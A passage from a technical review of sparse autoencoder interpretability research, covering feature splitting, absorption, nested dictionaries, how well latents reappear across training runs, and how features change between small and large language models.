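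Even the widest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

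Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the data. The researchers checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. With 12 million alive latents, this would be a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion alive latents.

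The model may still represent the rarer concepts. Two broader latents may together identify a rare concept, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify New York City. The SAE's training text also resembled the model's, so the results don't distinguish a concept that was rare in the SAE's training text from one that was rare in the model's and that the model learned poorly. The count of alive latents is also uncertain, because a latent active on fewer than one token in 10 million would often look dead in a sample of 10 million tokens.

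The rule is also consistent with a lot of splitting. In Michaud and colleagues' model of SAE scaling, a dictionary of *N* latents that gave one latent to each feature would reach features with a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With their lower estimate of α, 0.5, the widest Claude dictionary should reach concepts almost 40 times rarer than the narrowest one. The rule Templeton and colleagues found implies only about 11 times. If common features kept taking extra latents, the frequency would instead be proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$, which gives about 13 times for a β of 0.05. This fits a wide dictionary that uses many of its extra latents for features the narrowest one already had, but the comparison is only suggestive, because α comes from a different model and the frequency of a name is a rough stand-in for the frequency of a feature.

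### Sorting new latents from redivided ones

Examples such as San Francisco and earthquakes cannot show how much of a wider dictionary is new. Leask and colleagues measured this with SAE stitching, which extends their test of inserting single latents to whole dictionaries. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries and to two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

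1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, find the most similar direction in the narrower one, as measured by cosine similarity.
2. Call the latent novel if this similarity is below a threshold. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the narrower dictionary one at a time, measuring the change in reconstruction error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every old latent that it resembles closely enough to pass the threshold. Then take each linked group in turn and swap its old latents for its new ones.

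Adding novel latents raises L0, because more latents are then active on each input. The swaps lower it on average, because the wider dictionary expresses the same information with fewer active latents. By following these steps, the researchers could move gradually from one dictionary to the next, with the error falling on average along the way. (An individual swap usually increased the error.)

They chose the threshold after adding each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one separately. Latents with a similarity below about 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while those above it tended to increase it. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that the new latent correctly contributes a vector of length *a*, and that the narrower dictionary already supplies the part of this vector that lies along its own nearest direction, at an angle θ. Before the addition, the perpendicular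 part is missing. After it, the part along the old direction counts twice. The squared errors are

$$\text{before: } a^2\sin^2\theta \qquad\qquad \text{after: } a^2\cos^2\theta$$

so the addition helps only if cos θ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

For the Gemma dictionaries, the change came at a similarity of about 0.4, possibly because several old latents each overlapped with part of the new one. Three mutually perpendicular latents, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the new latent, would account for 3 × 0.16 = 48% of its squared length, close to the 50% at which adding the new latent stops helping.

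Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the narrowest. One of them responds to "make sure", and the closest latents in the narrower dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, closing about half of the gap between the two dictionaries.

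Even between dictionaries of the same width, Leask and colleagues classed 94% of latents as reconstruction latents, which leaves about 6% as novel. The 43% is far above this, so most of it probably comes from the greater width. The share varies with the pair of dictionaries, however. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the stitching results as showing that only a third of latents are novel when the width doubles.

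None of these percentages is a count of new features, because the similarity threshold can misclassify latents in both directions. A latent that combines three perpendicular old latents equally has a similarity of 0.58 to each of them, so with a threshold of 0.7 it would count as novel although it contains no new information. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, the latent for "parent with child" has a similarity of 0.71 to the parent's direction, so it would count as a reconstruction latent even if the narrower dictionary had nothing for labradors.

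Leask and colleagues also found merged latents, each of which resembled more than one latent in the narrower dictionary. This is stronger evidence of merging than the links in the mathematics diagram, because the threshold is much stricter. If two old latents are perpendicular, a new one can have a similarity above 0.7 to both only if it is an almost even mixture of them. The method would classify an uneven mixture as a descendant of one old latent or as a novel latent, so it probably misses many merges.

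### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations directly with a meta-SAE, which rebuilds each latent's direction from a few simpler directions called meta-latents. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four on average to reconstruct each direction.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby includes meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

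To test whether these descriptions were informative, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's own description from five options. Across 1,000 latents, it was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This is a fairly easy test, since the four wrong answers described latents chosen at random. Choosing between descriptions of similar latents, such as one for Einstein and one for another German physicist, would be harder.

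The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore consist largely of directions that a narrow dictionary also finds.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. This is still far more than chance overlap would give, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. But the remaining 45% could include parts specific to Einstein, as well as parts the meta-SAE missed. An Einstein latent might also contain the "scientist" direction because it has absorbed the "scientist" feature. The decomposition is good evidence that the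 latent is not a basic unit, but it does not show that GPT-2 Small has no separate feature for Einstein.

### How much absorption happens

To measure absorption, researchers need to know when a general latent should be active. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, because these are known with certainty and Gemma 2 2B can usually identify them. They trained a linear probe to recognise each first letter from the model's activations, then looked for the Gemma Scope latents that matched each probe. None of the dictionaries had latents that recognised first letters as well as the probes did.

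They looked most closely at the "short" latent, which had taken over from the main latent for words starting with S. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But its value was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

They then tested whether the model used the "starts with S" component that the "short" latent had absorbed. In a prompt that asked for the first letter of "short", setting this latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from the latent, so the model had been relying on the absorbed component.

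To apply the same idea to hundreds of dictionaries, they first had to allow for ordinary splitting, such as the split between capital and lowercase L. They trained small classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on. They counted an extra latent as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.03. Next they collected the words on which every one of these latents was silent but the probe was right. A word counted as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, and that latent's direction had a small positive similarity to the probe's. The absorption rate is

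$$\frac{\text{words where another latent has taken over}}{\text{words whose first letter the probe identifies}}$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in the 65,000-latent dictionaries than in the 16,000-latent ones, and it rose as L0 fell. Raising L0 does not fully solve the problem, because first-letter latents in high-L0 dictionaries missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

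The measured rates are probably too low because they leave out cases in which the general latent is only weakly active or several specific latents together replace it. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it outputs the answer, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect.

Width also affected how well the researchers could change the model's answer. They set the latent for a word's real first letter to zero and turned on the latent for another letter. This worked better with the 16,000-latent dictionaries than with the 65,000-latent ones. Even in the best cases, it completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. Trying to suppress a behaviour with one latent could likewise work on some inputs and fail on others.

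### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries one inside another. The first has 2,048 latents, the second has those and 4,096 more, and so on up to 65,536. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the loss is

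$$L(x) = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

plus a small term that helps to revive dead latents. There is no sparsity penalty. Instead, the SAE keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so that a fixed average number of latents are active on each. The same rule without nesting gives the BatchTopK SAE, their main point of comparison.

In the example of dogs and labradors, nesting helps if the parent latent is in the first dictionary and the child latent is only in the second. If the parent latent stopped firing on labradors, the first dictionary would have no way to represent them, and its squared error on those inputs would rise from 1 to 2. This increase discourages the gap in the parent's firing. If both latents were in the first dictionary, nesting would add no such pressure, so the choice of dictionary sizes affects which general latents nesting protects.

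In a model trained on simple children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 latents had a general latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the general latent did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general latent that activated on these names too.

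On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the 65,536-latent Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. Its latents were also less similar to one another, which suggests less composition. Both SAEs used the same training data in the same order, so the gaps in the BatchTopK dictionary came mostly from its loss function. Probes had already indicated that the network represented first letters.

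The drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the model, its predictions were about as good as with the other designs, at least when many latents were active. But the absorption test covers only first letters in one layer of one model, so the rate could be quite different for the kinds of features a safety monitor might follow.

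Nesting may also make it easier to choose a width. Leask and colleagues tested how well a single latent from each of their GPT-2 dictionaries could classify text in eight datasets. The best width depended on the dataset, so they recommended trying several widths. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They found that performance on most of their tests stayed level or improved as width increased, while the other designs often got worse.

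The wider dictionaries captured information that narrower ones had missed and redivided what the narrower ones had already found, but the model itself did not change. Claude 3 Sonnet did not learn about earthquakes or start dividing San Francisco into 11 parts when Templeton and colleagues trained a wider dictionary on it. A team that retrains its dictionary at a new width therefore needs to retest any monitor built on a latent, even if the model is the same.

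## Experiments that retrain the dictionary on the same model

A researcher who trains one SAE on each of two models can't tell how much of any mismatch between their features comes from the SAEs rather than the models. Retraining the SAE on a single model, with the same activations but new random starting weights, shows how much mismatch the SAEs alone can cause.

Leask and colleagues found that about 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same width. Later experiments with other SAE designs found much less agreement.

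### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents on each input, for a fixed *k*. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

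An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so the researchers had to match them between the two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

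Only 42% of latents passed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%. This doesn't show that larger models have less reproducible features, because the Llama dictionaries were also wider, and widening the dictionary reduced the overlap even within Pythia. Letting several latents share the same nearest counterpart, instead of pairing them one-to-one, barely changed the result.

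They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would be unmatched after eight comparisons. So some latents must reappear in almost every SAE, while others almost never do.

Some of the unmatched latents have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell active examples from inactive ones 87% of the time. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked pairs in which one latent had a good description and the other a poor one, and shared latents had better descriptions on average. Still, a team that trained only the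 second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reliably each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For a latent *i* in one of these SAEs, with decoder direction $d_i$, they estimated the probability of reappearance as

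$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

A latent with direction $d_i$ counted as stable if at least 95% of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to $d_i$, and as unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

Next, the researchers tested how much each group mattered by setting randomly chosen latents to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction was fed back into the model.

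Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%.

These results are fairly reassuring for reusing findings about latents that have a large effect on the model's output, but less so for monitoring rare behaviours. A latent that is active on one token in a million has almost no effect on average loss, however important those tokens are, and Paulo and Belrose found that the most rarely active latents were the least likely to reappear.

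Reappearance is also a useful check on latents that look meaningful, because a good description is weak evidence that training found a particular direction in the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score well. Shi and colleagues review a related experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who froze parts of SAEs at their random starting values or kept the directions close to them. Descriptions of these SAEs' latents scored 0.87 for fit, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

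### Two sets of directions for one plane

A latent from one SAE can fail to reappear in another even when both represent the same part of activation space. Suppose some activations lie in a plane at a distance of 1 from the origin, equally often at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. One SAE could have latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

Both SAEs can reconstruct every activation perfectly. The first needs one latent for an activation at 0 degrees and two for an activation at 60 degrees, because the directions at 0 and 120 degrees add up to it. The second needs two latents at 0 degrees and one at 60. Each uses 1.5 latents on average, with the same mean L1, so their losses are equal. But every latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs share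 no latents, even though their latents span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that much of the instability in real SAEs arises this way. They found that each SAE's unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space than equally large samples of stable latents. Unstable latents occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and stable ones about 620, by a measure that gives less weight to dimensions in which the latents' directions vary little. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents also captured other SAEs' unstable latents well.

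This region is only relatively low-dimensional. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of a typical vector's squared length, so considerable overlap is expected by chance. More persuasively, a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their directions worked about as well on other SAEs, with an F1 score of around 0.7. But a team can't work out which property to monitor just from knowing that a latent lies somewhere in a region of several hundred dimensions.

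The researchers also tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane and the other 80 pointing in any direction. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane probably can't explain all of this. Directions up to 46 degrees apart count as a match at a threshold of 0.7, and a dictionary with 20 directions spread around the plane would nearly always have one that close. The SAEs may have used fewer directions in the plane or mixed in some from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has this origin.

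### The design of the SAE

Instability depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs use one dictionary trained to work with several values of *k*.

| SAE type | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
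|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable, which helps to explain the high agreement in earlier studies. Their worse reconstruction of the activations can't fully explain this stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and still had more stable latents. The larger number of active latents probably isn't responsible either, since within both types the SAE with more active latents was less stable.

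Absorption is another possible cause of disagreement between runs. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, suggested in an earlier post that runs might absorb different features and end up with similar losses. In their later paper, Paulo and Belrose argue that this is not the main explanation, because absorption increases with longer training and with fewer active latents, but both changes made their SAEs agree more.

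### Whether more data helps

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations. They compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the percentage of shared latents rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 41.1% and then 47.3%. It also rose with more data on Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B.

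Reconstruction needed much less data. Ghosh and colleagues scored how well Gemma predicted text when reconstructions replaced its own activations. A score of 1 means it predicted as well as with the original activations, and 0 means it predicted as badly as with those activations set to zero. BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored only 0.007 lower on average than those trained on 500 million. Two SAEs can therefore preserve a model's predictions almost equally well while having hardly any closely matching latents.

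However, this experiment doesn't show how well two SAEs would agree if both had plenty of data and different starting weights. In each comparison, one SAE was trained on less data than the other. The SAEs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. SAEs with independent starting weights could agree less.

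Gerasimov and colleagues varied the starting weights while increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As the data grew, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps to explain why. They prove that as a dataset grows, an SAE trained on all of it and another trained on a fixed fraction of it will converge on the same directions if certain conditions hold. One condition is that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Another is that only one set of directions, ignoring their order, achieves that loss. The plane example violates the second condition because two sets of directions do equally well. If Paulo and Belrose are right that training can settle in many different local minima, that would violate the first. Collecting more activations doesn't guarantee either condition.

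Combining several SAEs may be more useful. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from independent runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a little more training, the resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that extra training, so a team using this method should check reproducibility again afterward.

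### The same-model baseline

A mismatch between the dictionaries of two models is evidence that the models have different features only if it is larger than the mismatch between two dictionaries of the same model. Making this comparison requires at least two SAEs for each model, trained from different starting weights.

In a hypothetical experiment, a team trains two SAEs on a small model and two on a large one, then looks for matching latents within each pair.

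| Dictionaries compared | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Two from the small model | 60% |
| Two from the large model | 56% |
| One from each model | 50% |

The change of model accounts for only about 6 to 10 percentage points of the mismatch in the last row. About half of the latents there go unmatched, but 40% to 44% go unmatched even when the model stays the same. If the match rate in the last row were 58%, the comparison would provide no evidence of a difference.

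The team can't use another study's baseline, because instability varies too much. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 22% in one layer of GPT-2. In one layer of Pythia 160M, that share rose from 6% to 47% when they made the dictionary four times as wide.

The baseline must also use the same matching method as the comparison between models. A study that matches latents across models by activation correlation can't use figures like Paulo and Belrose's as its baseline, because those come from comparing directions. Shared starting weights can distort the comparison too. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed, so these dictionaries may match more closely than independently trained ones would.

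Even when the overall match rate equals the baseline, the models may differ in a few important features, and stable latents are the best place to look for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 latents reappear in nearly every SAE trained on the small model, and that 4,500 of these also match latents in most SAEs trained on the large one. Retraining the SAE on the small model seldom makes such latents disappear, so the other 500 are good candidates for real differences. The large model's SAEs might still have split some of them into narrower latents, so the team should train a new readout for the property each one represents before concluding that the large model lacks it.

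## Comparisons of small and large models

Retraining an SAE leaves the network unchanged, but comparing a small model with a large one involves two networks and often two dictionaries. Researchers then have to work out whether any difference in features comes from the networks or the dictionaries.

### Neuron splitting

The idea that features divide as models grow predates the use of SAEs on language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, studied individual neurons in models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Neurons in ordinary language models are often polysemantic, so the researchers changed the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's input into its output, to

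$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. A single strong activation, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while an activation spread over several neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the network to give a feature its own neuron. In models with up to 40 layers, raters who spent a minute or two on each neuron found a plausible meaning for about 60% of them, compared with about 35% in ordinary models.

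While exploring these models, Elhage and colleagues noticed several cases in which one neuron in a small model seemed to become several in a larger one. A small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, while a larger model had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". A small model also had a neuron for tokens that occur in English but were German in context, while a larger model had neurons for single German tokens, such as "die". They called this neuron splitting and said they had not investigated it in detail.

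Neurons can change between models even when the features they represent stay the same. The small model might already distinguish a hexadecimal "3" from a hexadecimal "4" but store the distinction in superposition, spread over many neurons. A larger layer has room to give each character its own neuron. Someone looking only at neurons would then see one neuron become 16, even though both models have the same features.

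The SoLU models could well have features hidden in this way. They matched the performance of ordinary models only after the researchers added a normalisation step, which amplifies weak activations. The researchers suspect that this step allows the models to keep using features that have no neurons of their own. Training a readout for hexadecimal "3" on the small model would help to show whether it has such a hidden feature. If the readout worked, the larger model would have rearranged a distinction that the smaller one already made.

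The descriptions of the neurons are also uncertain, because they come from the text on which each neuron was most active. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues said they had become more pessimistic about this method, since a neuron can look specific when strongly active but respond to other things when weakly active. The examples do not show whether the larger model kept a general hexadecimal neuron, which would matter most to a team with a hexadecimal detector.

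### Sparse probes on seven model sizes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic test of how features change with model size. It used seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven had the same general design and training data, which usually differ between small and large models.

The researchers labelled text for more than 100 features, including its language, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For each feature they trained sparse probes, classifiers that use at most *k* neurons from one layer. They began with 256 neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained the probe and repeated this until one neuron was left. They measured each probe's F1 score on new text and kept the score from the best layer in each model. If a probe does as well with one neuron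 as with 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron.

Features became more concentrated on average as the models grew, but there were three patterns, and some individual features appeared and disappeared in no clear order.

| Features | Change in larger models | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons needed | Only larger models give many of these features their own neurons |
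| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change | Even small models learn them |
| Some simple text features, such as capital letters | More neurons needed | Several specific neurons replace a general one |

The researchers interpreted the last row as neuron splitting. They suggested that a large model might have separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in Python constants and in shouting on the internet. If these made up 50%, 30% and 20% of capitalised tokens, and a separate neuron detected each perfectly, the best single neuron would have no false positives but would miss half the capitalised tokens, for an F1 of 0.67. The best two neurons together would score 0.89, and all three would score 1. The feature would look less concentrated, although the model could still identify every capitalised token.

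Superposition could also make a probe need several neurons, because each neuron would respond to capital letters along with unrelated things, and only their combined activity would be reliable. If the neurons were instead specific, each should miss many cases but give few false alarms, and usually only one should be active at a time. Neurons in superposition should each give many false alarms and be active together. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern for compound words, where groups of polysemantic neurons together picked out phrases such as "social security".

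For splitting, they proposed testing more directly by training a probe to predict a general neuron's value from the sum of a few more specific ones. To apply this across sizes, one would run both models on the same text and try to predict the value of the small model's capital-letter neuron from neurons in the large model. A good match would show that the specific neurons together cover the same cases as the general one.

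Such a test would need a baseline from a second model of the small size. It would not show whether the small model could already distinguish a Python constant from an abbreviation. Finding that out would require a probe for Python constants in the small model.

The number of neurons also makes the other patterns harder to interpret. The smallest model had about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the largest had 44 times as many chances for a neuron to fit a label by coincidence. This effect is probably modest, because if the neurons' scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 524,000 would be only about a fifth further above the average than the best of 12,000. Chance should also have raised the scores for parts of speech and compound words, but those scores hardly changed.

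The number of neurons may matter more for interventions. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero in the smallest model, its loss on French text rose by an average of 8%. Doing the same in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 44 times as many neurons, roughly as expected if the larger model spread the same function evenly across all its neurons. But two models are too few to establish that the effect shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons, and the larger model might instead have backup neurons or separate ones for different aspects of French. In any of these cases, a neuron in the larger model could detect French well even if changing it barely affected the model's behaviour.

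Sparse probes can find only the features that researchers have thought to label, and the labels may not match the categories the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues first identified some neurons as responding to particular kinds of athlete. These neurons turned out to respond to particular sports more generally, except for the "hockey" neuron, which seemed to be about Canada. They warn that if larger models use more specific features, a labelled dataset made for models of one size may work less well for models of another.

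People may also find a larger model's features harder to name. Raters found a plausible meaning for 42% of neurons in the 64-layer SoLU model, compared with 60% in smaller ones. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the larger model's neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would struggle to recognise in a minute or two, but they couldn't rule out that the activation function worked less well at that size. If the first explanation is right, studies that rely on quick human labels will tend to miss what is new in large models.

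### Rarer features in a regular order

Gurnee and colleagues drew on a theory from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) to explain why some features gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. In this theory, a network's knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, such as facts, algorithms or basic skills, each of which the network has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network learns quanta in the same order but learns more of them.

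A quantum is a piece of computation and may not correspond to exactly one feature. But if features follow the same pattern, a larger model should have nearly all the features of a smaller one, plus rarer ones. That would make reuse easier, because growth would mostly add features rather than change existing ones.

The theory also explains why loss falls smoothly as models grow. Michaud and colleagues assume that the *k*-th most common quantum is useful on a share of inputs

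$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

and that learning it lowers the loss on those inputs by a fixed amount. After the network has learned the first *n* quanta, the loss it could still remove comes from all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters *N*, so the removable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For six sizes of Pythia, the researchers measured an α of 0.083 (a seventh did not fit the trend). A model with ten times as many parameters would learn ten times as many quanta. With the measured α, its rarest quantum would be about 12 times rarer than the smaller model's, and the removable loss would fall by only 17%.

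They tested the predicted order on artificial data with 500 parity subtasks, each using its own set of three bits. Extra bits indicated which subtask to do, and some subtasks were much more common than others. Networks with more neurons learned more subtasks, roughly from most common to rarest. Each subtask went from unlearned to learned quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Varying the size of the network gave noisier results than varying the amount of data. The researchers suggest that the starting weights may influence which subtasks a network learns. Their data experiments all used the same random seed, which would have hidden this effect. A small and a large language model always start from different weights, so even if the theory is right, some of the small model's rarer features might be missing from the large one.

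Evidence from real language models is weaker. On some tokens, the loss of the Pythia models dropped sharply at one size, as it should if prediction depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Predicting those tokens might depend on many quanta, or the models might improve gradually, with no discrete units. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

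They also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens whose predictions seemed to depend on the same parameters. Group sizes followed a power law in rank with an exponent of about −1.24, which agrees with the theory's prediction of −1.08 given the researchers' estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. But an experiment on one model cannot show that larger models keep its skills and add to them, and the researchers acknowledge that scaling might completely change what networks learn.

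*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model can accurately predict how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Other theories also derive similar loss curves without assuming discrete skills, for instance from the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

Estimates from SAE latents also differ on how fast frequencies fall. The work on feature manifolds estimated an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from the latents in Gemma Scope, far above 0.083. This does not refute the theory, because the models differ and latents are only candidates for features, but the gap makes it harder to treat quanta and latents as the same units.

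The quantization model also doesn't account for neuron splitting. In the model's simplest form, a larger network adds quanta without changing the old ones. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, might be more realistic. Refinement would fit better into such a theory, since a network could learn to recognise German words in general and later learn to recognise particular ones.

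### An abrupt threshold at 410 million parameters

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for concepts from academic subjects such as physics, law and history in ten Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts, while the next model, with 410 million, activated about 95%. This sudden jump differs from the steady growth we would expect if larger models added features in order of frequency.

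The researchers did not train a separate dictionary for each model. They trained one on the largest model's activations, taken at the last token of 26,074 exam questions. It had 512 latents, only one of which could be active on each question. A language model then described each latent. To apply this dictionary to the other models, they rotated each model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible on the same questions. If $X_m$ contains the activations of model *m*, the rotation $W$ minimises

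$$\lVert X_m W - X_{12B} \rVert$$

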